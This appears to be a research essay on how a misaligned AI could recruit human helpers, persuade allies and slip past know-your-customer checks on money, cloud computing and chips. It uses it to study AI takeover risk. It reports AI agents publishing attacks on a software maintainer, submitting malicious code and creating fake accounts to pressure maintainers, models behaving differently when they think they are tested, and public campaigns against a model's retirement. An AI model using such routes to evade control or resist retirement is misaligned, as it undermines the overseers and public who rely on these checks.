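North Korea earns money by getting its computer specialists remote jobs at American companies under false identities. The companies help unwittingly, but the schemes also need people in the United States who know they are helping to deceive an employer, even if they don't know whom they are helping. One of them, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. She charged $176,850 for this (Fortune, 2025). She received a 102-month prison sentence, according to FedAgent's *North Korean Remote Worker Scheme Nets Prison Time for Two Americans*. Two men in New Jersey, whose scheme reached more than 100 companies,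 received sentences of 108 and 92 months (The Washington Times, 2026).

American investigators have caught quite a few of these helpers. In one nationwide operation, they searched 29 known or suspected premises in 16 states and seized 29 financial accounts, the Justice Department announced. Two more men later received 18-month sentences, becoming the seventh and eighth US-based helpers sentenced in five months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The helpers could be caught because they had homes and bank accounts in the United States, while most of the workers they helped were overseas.

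Russia has used the internet to recruit people for sabotage in Europe. In March 2024, a fire damaged a warehouse in east London where a business stored supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man, had arranged the fire for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, after making contact on Telegram. Other men set the fire for money. Police identified those involved using CCTV and messages on their phones. In 2025 a court jailed Earl for 17 years and gave five others shorter sentences. In Poland, the authorities arrested 16 people in 2023 over a network watching railway lines used for aid to Ukraine, and a court convicted 14 of them that December. Ukraine's security service says it has arrested hundreds of people, many of them teenagers, whom Russian handlers recruited online.

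The best-known case of deception is the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in February 2017. Two women attacked him with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a video show. Police found them through the airport's CCTV and arrested both within three days, but four North Korean suspects had left the country on the day of the killing. In 2019, prosecutors dropped the murder charge against one woman, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and was released a month later. No court made a final ruling on whether their story was true.

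In all these cases the authorities caught many of the helpers but few of the people who gave the orders. They caught most of the helpers only after the job, or after years of smaller jobs. Such late arrests may be enough against North Korea, which needs new helpers to keep earning and will find it harder to recruit them if the old ones go to prison. They would be less effective against an AI that needs each helper only once. An arrest would hurt such an AI only if investigators could use the helper's messages or payments to uncover the rest of the plan in time to stop it.

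These arrests don't show that secret employers usually fail, because nobody knows how many helpers the police never caught.

### How long fifty people keep a secret

Every helper might talk. Suppose a plan needs 50 helpers, and each independently has a 5% chance of making a report that exposes it. The chance that the plan stays secret is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If each helper's chance is only 0.1%, the plan has about a 95% chance of staying secret.

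The two results are so far apart that the argument depends mainly on the reporting rate, which nobody has measured. With 50 helpers, the plan has an even chance of staying secret if each has about a 1.4% chance of reporting it. A bigger plan needs a much lower rate. Even at 0.1% each, 1,000 people would all keep the secret only about 37% of the time. The odds also fall over time. If each of 50 people has a 1% chance of reporting in any given year, the chance that the secret lasts five years is again about 8%.

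A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. If the police or the website follow up only one report in ten, a 5% reporting rate has the same effect as a 0.5% rate, and the plan's chance of staying secret rises from 8% to 78%. Following up existing reports could be worth as much as persuading many more people to make them.

Christina Chapman's case gives a rough idea of how low the chance can be that a deceived company exposes the scheme. If each of 300 employers had independently had a 1% chance of exposing her whole scheme, the odds against its reaching all 300 would have been about 20 to 1. The real chance per company may therefore have been below 1%, even though companies have personnel departments and lawyers. But this is one of the largest such schemes that prosecutors have found, and others may have stayed smaller because somebody noticed sooner. Some of the 300 may also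 have become suspicious and dismissed the worker, which would have protected the company without exposing Chapman.

The calculation for 50 helpers, like the earlier one for ten gatekeepers, assumes independent decisions, which are unlikely if the helpers have all heard the same story. Suppose the AI's cover story is equally likely to be good or bad, and each helper has a 0.1% chance of reporting if it is good and a 9.9% chance if it is bad. The average chance is still 5%, but the plan now stays secret about 48% of the time instead of 8%, because a good story works on nearly everyone.

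Helpers who know one another can also share their suspicions. The staff of a single warehouse might work out together that the business makes no sense, but 50 people who each ran one errand in a different city would never get the chance. Public warnings would help both groups, though somebody would first have to discover a case. If newspapers reported that an AI had been hiring people to collect parcels, everyone who had collected one would have a reason to question the job.

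How much a helper knows affects the reporting rate. A helper who suspects nothing won't report anything, and one who knowingly joined a crime has plenty to report but may go to prison for taking part. The most useful witness is probably someone who took the job innocently and became suspicious halfway through. What that person does next depends partly on the law.

### Who is guilty

In English law, an innocent agent is someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. The law treats the agent almost as a tool and blames the person who used them. In the 16th-century case of Saunders and Archer, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The wife was not guilty of murder, because she didn't know about the poison. Her husband was guilty, although he didn't hand the apple to the child himself.

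Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, asks what happens if an AI gives the orders. An AI could divide a crime into legal errands and give each one to a different person. None of those people would be guilty if they knew nothing of the crime. The blame would normally pass to the planner, but the law doesn't recognise an AI as a person who can have a guilty mind. If the AI's user asked only for something lawful, such as making money, and its developer didn't foresee what it would do, nobody can be convicted for the harm to the victim.

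Krook considers the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the hired worker in each of five scenarios, including a criminal user, an unidentifiable one and a team of AI agents. He finds clear liability in one of the 20 combinations, where a user deliberately has an AI commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine there is none. Nine overstates the problem, because five of those are the AI itself, which the law never holds liable. But the other four include the user and the developer of a misaligned agent, which is the scenario closest to a takeover.

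Hired workers can be guilty of helping with a crime only if they know its essential facts, though deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowing. Someone who takes a well-paid job and makes a point of asking no questions may therefore be guilty. Krook also notes that if the user is untraceable, the worker may be the only person the police can find. This gives the police a strong reason to blame the worker, who may also hold the best evidence of what the AI asked for.

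Krook thinks that as the dangers of AI agents become better known, courts may come to expect workers to take reasonable care that an agent's instructions are lawful. Someone who let an agent send a huge sum of money through their account without checking why would then be negligent. He also proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for workers and users who take risks that are common knowledge.

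A duty to take care seems reasonable for the money transfer, which would make most people suspicious. It is harder to apply to the errand in Porto. A worker can't take much extra care with an AI client that the website lists as human, so the duty would work better if websites also had to label their clients accurately, as Mehta and Deshkumar recommend.

Strict liability could backfire. It might deter many people from taking odd jobs, but an employer with 100 applicants for a posting can lose half of them and still have 50. It would also discourage reporting, because a worker who realised too late what the errand was for would have to confess to an offence to report it. If that lowered the reporting rate among 50 helpers from 5% to 1%, the chance that the plan stayed secret would rise from 8% to about 61%. A law that made workers liable would therefore need to protect those who came forward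 promptly, including those who should have asked more questions at the start.

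## Persuading people to help knowingly

An AI would gain most from helpers who knew the truth and supported its aims, because no later discovery would make them stop helping. But it would have to reveal itself to recruit them, and anyone it failed to convince could report it.

Five studies published since 2025 have tested AI persuasion on a total of about 100,000 people. They found that AI can change opinions and get people to take small actions, but none tested whether it can persuade people to take a serious risk.

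### Changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated how much they agreed with a statement, on a 100-point scale, before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. They moved about 9 points towards the AI's position compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people about 16 points, or 26 if they had disagreed at the start.

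More capable AI might not be much more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped more, but about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. With some extra training, a small, freely available model became as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A misaligned AI could therefore probably persuade people without being the world's most advanced model, but no AI in these results came close to being able to talk anyone into anything.

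People lose little by changing their political opinions, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) put money at stake in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their main experiment had 1,242 participants. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a partner, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned more if they succeeded.

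Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was an AI and 59.9% when it was a person. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Some people would have chosen those answers anyway, so the difference between AI and human persuaders is more informative than either figure alone. The AI's influence weakened as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues think people complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. Anyone an AI recruited for a long plan would have months to notice that it was unreliable.

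Newer AI has out-persuaded stronger opponents. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues matched AI against 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views about 5 or 6 points further than the debaters did, depending on the analysis. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

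The debaters did not catch up even after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. They matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. It might lose this advantage on the telephone, where neither side can talk much faster than the other can listen, but the experiments didn't test speech.

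The effects also faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. To keep its supporters, an AI would have to keep talking to them. A chatbot that people use every day could do this easily, but each conversation would give them another chance to catch it in a lie.

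### From opinion to action

People can agree with an AI without doing anything to help it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured action by asking 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. The second experiment produced the 19.7-point increase mentioned earlier.

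Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much the conversations changed people's opinions was almost completely unrelated to how much they increased petition signing, with a correlation of 0.05. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing their opinions and the worst for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, whereas most of the people who changed their minds had not supported it before.

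In the 2026 experiments, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People gave 21 pence more on average than a comparison group after talking to an AI, and 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 and detected no effect of either conversation.

AI can therefore get people to act when the action is quick and lawful, requires little sacrifice, and serves a respectable cause. Someone who hid an AI from its developer could lose their job or their freedom, and would have plenty of time to reconsider. Researchers can't ethically ask people to commit serious crimes for an AI, so better evidence may have to come from real cases. People have committed such crimes for human strangers, as in the London warehouse fire.

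Average effects are also a poor guide to the few people an AI would most want to recruit. Suppose willingness to break the law for an AI follows a bell curve, and only one person in 10,000 is willing enough to act. The second petition experiment raised support for the petitions by 0.15 standard deviations, a small shift. If a conversation raised everyone's willingness by the same amount, nearly two people in 10,000 would agree. That would almost double the AI's recruits, but more than 9,990 people would have heard its illegal proposal and refused.

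Nobody knows whether conversation like this affects people's willingness to commit crimes. But the petition results suggest that an AI would do better to look for people who already sympathise with it than to convert its opponents.

### Knowing that it is an AI

Most of these results don't show how people respond to an AI that is open about itself. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be an AI, and the people who talked to debaters or AIs didn't know which they were talking to. In the petition experiments, the AI was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

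In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested disclosure directly by showing 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Older people were a partial exception, as they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

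*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a literature review, describes an experiment with a different result, in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. Attitudes may also have changed since Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024.

Labeling a message as AI-written might matter a great deal to a potential accomplice, even if it makes no difference to how people judge policy arguments. The case for paying student athletes is equally good whoever makes it, but if an AI asks for help escaping its developer's control, the listener has to decide whether to trust the AI.

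### People attached to a chatbot

Some people already trust an AI model. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users had talked to for over a year. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the old model within days. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes.

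OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The protest was larger this time, but the company retired the model two weeks after the announcement. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 29% mentioned users' rights. These percentages are approximate because Wu used another AI model to sort the posts.

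The first protest therefore gained GPT-4o about six more months, but the second did not prevent its retirement. The campaigners knew they were helping an AI, and what they did was legal. But OpenAI had some reason to retire the model. In April 2025, it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Wu also cites a member of OpenAI's technical staff who publicly called the model insufficiently aligned. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem; the model doesn't have to intend this effect.

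Some people have done more than post in a model's defence. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people whose chatbots had adopted a persona that claimed to be awake. The typical user began to post on the persona's behalf. Many users set up websites, campaigned for AI rights or shared prompts that brought out similar personas in other people's chatbots. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

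Some of the personas wrote plans to replace human civilisation, which Lopez found silly and unrealistic. The time and effort users gave the personas are more worrying. Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because they reinforce the user's false beliefs, but calls others harmless. The people most at risk seemed to be heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with mental illness or brain injuries, and those interested in mysticism. A follow-up post, *Persona Parasitology*, points out that the parasite comparison has so far mostly been used to describe the phenomenon, and considers what it would predict.

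It is hard to tell how common any of this is. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. Lopez searched for striking cases, which can't establish how many users are affected. The best available figure, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) takes from OpenAI, is that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. According to the report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If the same rate applied to all of them, about a million people would show such signs.

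If even a tiny fraction of a million people helped an AI, it would have hundreds of allies. But OpenAI's figure measures attachment, and there is no comparable figure for willingness to do anything risky. Many of these users may be lonely or unwell, and may have no access to anything an AI would need.

### Allies on principle

Other people might help because they thought it was right. Bengio and colleagues note that some people might remove the restrictions on an AI for ethical reasons, though how many is uncertain. Someone who believed that an AI was suffering might see this as a rescue. One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that people who spread AI personas may see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, in which case "misguided altruism" describes them better than parasitism.

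Some people also welcome the idea that AI will replace humanity. Chin and colleagues call them AI successionists and say their ideas have gradually gained momentum. A 2015 attempt to found a religion called Way of the Future reportedly aimed at worship of an AI-based godhead. Some of these movements were short-lived, but Chin and colleagues think a similar ideology could soon become popular.

Even successionists might refuse to help a particular AI take over. Some explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction, so they would object to a violent takeover. Others might want a successor whose goals they admire, so a misaligned AI would have to convince them that its goals qualify.

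The people who run AI companies might be an AI's most valuable allies. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also proposes that an AI could rise to power through human proxies, and it calls these leaders the most obvious first targets. It predicts that they would be unusually easy to win over, because they already believe that AI will turn out well and are proud of what they have built. This is speculation, and company leaders have staff and rivals who would tell them if they were making a mistake. But an AI wouldn't have to ask them to betray anyone. One commenter suggests that it would convince everyone that AI alignment was solved and then hurry companies into deploying robots. The leaders would then be unwitting helpers, like the factory workers in *AI 2027*.

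### Winning public support first

An AI could apply the same approach to the public. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, imagines a misaligned AI that understands people very well but can run only in a few large data centres. If it tried to seize weapons or factories and failed, people would switch it off, so it would first make switching it off politically difficult. It would win a little support at little risk, use that support to loosen the limits on what it could do, and then win more support.

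Some supporters might worship the AI, others might just like the prosperity it brought, and others would expect it to win and want to be on its side. A democracy would hesitate to suppress a large movement like this, and the company that owned the AI might not want to lose the income.

The essay's author is very uncertain about this and accepts that it depends on several conditions. The AI would have to remain persuasive but physically weak for a long time. It would also need to be well ahead of other AIs, because if many developers had capable AIs, at least one of those AIs would probably try a faster route. Another objection is that building a movement could be as risky as seizing a factory. The author replies that people watch for open threats more closely than for gradual changes in belief.

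The #keep4o campaign is a small example of how this might work, even if nobody planned it. Its supporters won at first and then lost. OpenAI had other models for ChatGPT users, which must have made it easier to disappoint the people who loved GPT-4o. A model would be harder to retire if it had millions of organised supporters or no adequate replacement.

The author also gives rough scores out of ten for current conditions: 2 for the protection that any movement gives a particular AI, and 8 for the difficulty of shutting down or severely limiting AI in general. These scores are subjective, but the contrast is plausible because AI now gets far more protection from people who need it for their work than from people who love it.

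### Pressure on people who refuse

An AI that fails to persuade someone can try to make refusal unpleasant. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the program, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026), and of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

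Shambaugh did not give way. He described the attack publicly in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and the agent later apologised, according to the blogger Matt in *Misaligned PRs*. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says he was following a policy that contributors must be human. That probably helped, because he could defend the rule instead of justifying a personal judgement about one agent.

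Refusing still took up Shambaugh's time and caused him trouble. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotes that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and later admitted the error. The agent could presumably write its attack in minutes, but Shambaugh had to correct both the agent and the journalists.

It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own initiative. 404 Media warns that people overhype such agents, and that humans have posed as AIs on a social network meant for AIs. The person running MJ Rathbun later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to a follow-up by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki has archived. The operator didn't explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

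A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. As far as the institute knows, none of the agents' unsanctioned actions in those tests succeeded, so this maintainer seems not to have given way either. Fake accounts could be harder to resist than one angry post, because a maintainer who thinks several users want a change may start to doubt their own judgement.

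*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think they are not being tested.

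Two refusals are too few to show that pressure from AI agents usually fails. Both cases became public, and in both a named project or institution dealt with what had happened. A volunteer who accepted an agent's code to avoid being attacked online would probably never tell anyone.

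## Customer checks on money, computing power, chips and DNA

A know-your-customer (KYC) check gives a seller a rule to cite, as the matplotlib policy did for Scott Shambaugh. Banks have had to make such checks for decades, and governments now require or encourage some of them for computing power, AI chips and made-to-order DNA, all of which an AI attempting a takeover might want to buy. The checks have mostly done badly in tests, and even a well-run check works much better against an AI acting alone than against one with a human ally.

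### How a check works, and what a human front can hide

Suppose Maria, a real person with a clean record, knowingly sets up a consulting company for an AI and asks a bank for an account.

The bank first identifies its customer from Maria's passport and the company's registration papers. This check would stop an AI that had nobody to send, and perhaps one that had invented a person, but Maria passes because her passport is genuine.

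Next the bank looks for the beneficial owner, the real person behind the company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) quotes an American rule that defines this as any individual who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. Human criminals often hide behind a nominee, a professional stand-in who may act for hundreds of companies without knowing what they do. But an AI that controls a company isn't an individual in law, so if Maria owns all the shares, she can name herself as the owner and arguably be telling the truth. A bank could ask whether an AI system makes the company's decisions. Maria might lie, but lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, for which prosecutors could charge her.

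The bank also has to judge what the account is for. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), restates that American banks must understand the purpose of a customer relationship well enough to draw up a risk profile. Maria can say that she rents servers to analyse markets, as many honest companies do.

After opening the account, the bank watches for changes. This is probably its best chance of noticing Maria, because a consultancy that has no clients but keeps buying servers and robot parts doesn't fit the description it gave. But the bank sees only the payments that pass through it, and a careful AI could have the company earn fees from real clients.

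If something looks wrong, the bank reports it to FinCEN. The report doesn't have to mention AI, because a consultancy without clients is suspicious whoever runs it. US law also forbids banks from telling customers about these reports, so neither Maria nor the AI would learn from the bank that anyone had noticed.

A check can therefore establish that Maria exists and formally owns her company. None of the steps would directly show who instructs her, unless she discloses it or the payments reveal it.

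### Money

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the early steps on a large scale in their "Global Shell Games" experiments with shell companies, which have no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. Firms that set up such companies for a fee are supposed to identify the real owner.

In the first round, in 2010–11, the researchers posed as consultants who wanted a company and sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 of these firms in more than 170 jurisdictions. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, report that 4,365 emails got no answer, 747 got a refusal, and 1,418 got a request for some identity document. Another 616, or 22% of the replies, got an offer of a company with no identification required.

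The researchers used these results to calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. The count was about 11 worldwide, about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and 12 in developing countries. It was more than 25 in offshore financial centres, so untraceable companies were hardest to get in the places with the worst reputations.

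American firms did especially badly. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, only 9 of 1,722 asked for proper identification. That figure overstates the failure, because most of the others never answered. But 274 of the 660 American replies offered a company without any identification.

A second round in 2020–21 sent about 5,400 emails. By then many countries had tightened their rules, and some had set up public registers of company owners. The share of emails that led to an untraceable company was 10%, up from 8.7%, and the share of firms that complied fully had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the decline may not be real, but the results offer little evidence that a decade of reform had helped. The registers were part of the problem because they didn't verify what people entered. Britain's, for example, listed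 a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has begun verifying the identities of directors and owners since the second round, so the results don't reflect that change.

An AI that can write emails could easily approach ten firms. If it obtained an untraceable company, it could own property without trusting someone like Maria, though it would still need a bank account.

Banks face stricter rules than company-formation firms, which many countries barely regulate. Banks are supposed to follow a "risk-based approach", giving riskier customers more scrutiny. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this by legally setting up a dozen companies around the world and asking some 5,000 banks for accounts. Some companies came from countries associated with corruption or terrorism, and others from Australia and New Zealand. Some emails stressed that the owner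 wanted secrecy. The researchers received 3,532 replies to 15,563 requests, or 22.7%.

The banks treated risky and safe companies much alike. The 116 scholars whom the researchers had asked to predict the results had expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk. Banks did refuse somewhat more often when the email demanded secrecy or the company had links to Pakistan, which the researchers used to signal a risk of terrorist financing. They did not ask such customers for more documents. Potential reward made just as little difference, and a company with revenue of $30 million got about the same treatment as one with $500,000. In a summary of the published version, *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman conclude that the rules don't work. In the study's abstract, they more mildly describe banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects.

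The researchers attribute this to large organisations following scripts, which can easily require a copy of a passport but not a judgement about whether a company makes sense. Their most worrying finding for AI takeover fits this explanation. About a third of the banks and other firms that asked for identity documents didn't specify that these had to belong to the real owner, and would have accepted the passport of whoever was writing on the company's behalf.

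The researchers judged each bank only by what it asked for in emails, so they didn't measure what it might have discovered later, while opening the account or watching the payments. Most banks also never replied, though this seems to have had little to do with caution, since about 75% had ignored a harmless question that the researchers sent beforehand.

Later monitoring isn't very reliable either. Bank of America admitted violations in the October 2026 order, part of a $1.2 billion settlement. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* concludes that banks need to give investigators real authority and properly oversee their monitoring software. American Express was fined $350 million over failures that allegedly included not properly detecting and reporting $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over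 Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. A warning doesn't always help. Pape (2026), in *BMO payments partner to pay $12M for serving shell companies*, describes a payment processor that had a problem with disputed charges, which a consultant flagged in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission says new shell accounts continued to appear until 2023.

Enforcement seems to change behaviour. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators didn't enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply. The offshore centres may be another example, since they had been under heavy international pressure for years. In the first Global Shell Games round, behaviour tended to be better in countries with stricter rules on paper, but those rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries.

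As of late 2026, American banks still have to identify the beneficial owners of business customers. In November, FinCEN proposed three changes to this requirement, including one to how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). In March 2025, the government exempted companies formed in the United States from a separate plan for companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. The exemption would cover Maria's company if she had formed it there.

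### Computing power

Cloud companies rent out computing power to anyone with a payment method, and in 2023 American ones were not required to verify their customers' identities. Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for the largest customers, modelled on banking. Providers would identify each company and its owners, ask what the computing power was for, monitor whether the pattern of use matched that purpose, and report high-risk cases to the government.

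They argue that cloud access is easier to control than hardware. A government can't recall an exported chip, but a provider can cut off a customer at any moment. The provider already tracks how much computing power each customer uses, because it bills by the hour.

They did not design the scheme mainly to stop a misaligned AI, but in a footnote they consider an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more machines to copy itself onto. They suggest that providers make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity, which Maria's company is.

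The proposed threshold would also miss a lot. Egan and Heim suggested starting with customers who use as much computing power as training a model like GPT-4 took, which at the time would have covered only a handful of projects. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. At the 10^14 operations per second that Karnofsky assumed for each AI copy, a customer could run around 6,000 copies for a year before reaching the threshold. The proposal was also limited to training AI and left the running of finished systems for later.

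A customer's purpose is also hard to check. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, designed so that even the provider can't see the customer's data. The provider can still see how many chips a customer wants and how the chips are connected. Those details help to distinguish training an AI from running one, but they wouldn't show whether the customer is an AI running copies of itself or a company running a chatbot.

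If a threshold is published, customers also know how much they can buy without scrutiny. Egan and Heim suggest that providers should share information to recognise when one buyer is using several accounts, but American antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along similar lines. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department never brought the rule into force. It would not have covered an American helping an AI, because it applied only to foreign customers.

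The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is about China. In a press release, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), says it wants to stop buyers from getting round chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chinese-owned subsidiaries elsewhere also count.

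"Significant" means more than 12 million units of an official measure of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres are counted together towards this limit. The rule also covers a change of use after the sale. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and exporters can't escape it by deliberately avoiding the facts. They therefore have a strong reason to ask data centres about their customers, which could build up records and expertise useful against other threats. But the questions are about where a customer is headquartered, so a misaligned AI developed in California, with an ally in Ohio, would pass. The same rule also formally abolished most of the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce.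 The abolished parts included a control on exporting model weights, the files that make up a trained AI.

The remote-access rule is too new for anyone to have tested it. The best evidence on whether AI agents can get past cloud providers' checks by themselves comes from RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. The tasks measure the skills an AI would need to copy itself without help, such as obtaining money and computing power. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. Models could rent servers from cloud providers in these tests, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

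The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that AI systems' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* mentions identity checks among the tasks at which AI systems were increasingly successful. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and the institute had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. But the institute tested models released by October 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts on a real software platform, though opening an account there is much easier than passing a bank's checks.

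An identity check that relies on documents and a video call will probably get weaker as AI gets better at faking both. A check that requires someone to appear in person would stay effective for longer, and it would also force the AI to find a human to appear on its behalf.

Customer checks do nothing about theft. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 didn't apply for an account first.

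### Chips

An AI with its own chips wouldn't depend on a cloud provider that could cut it off. American controls on chip sales are again mostly about China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. This requirement dates from November 2023. The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

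Some chip export licences now depend on the buyer's own customer checks. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the company that receives the chips must use rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also list remote users connected with any of eight countries and territories, including China, Russia and North Korea. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips are what the exporter says they are.

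Nobody has run an experiment on chip sellers like the ones on banks, so the evidence consists of estimates of smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to work from court cases, press reports and what resellers were offering.

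Even the low figure means that thousands of chips got past sellers who were supposed to know where the chips were going. If the middle figure is right and all the chips were H100s, they could at best run about 1.4 million of Karnofsky's AI copies, since an H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. But the buyers included large businesses in a country with a huge demand for chips, and they had an industry of middlemen to help them. An AI would have to build such a network or pay to use an existing one, and every middleman would be another person who might reveal the scheme.

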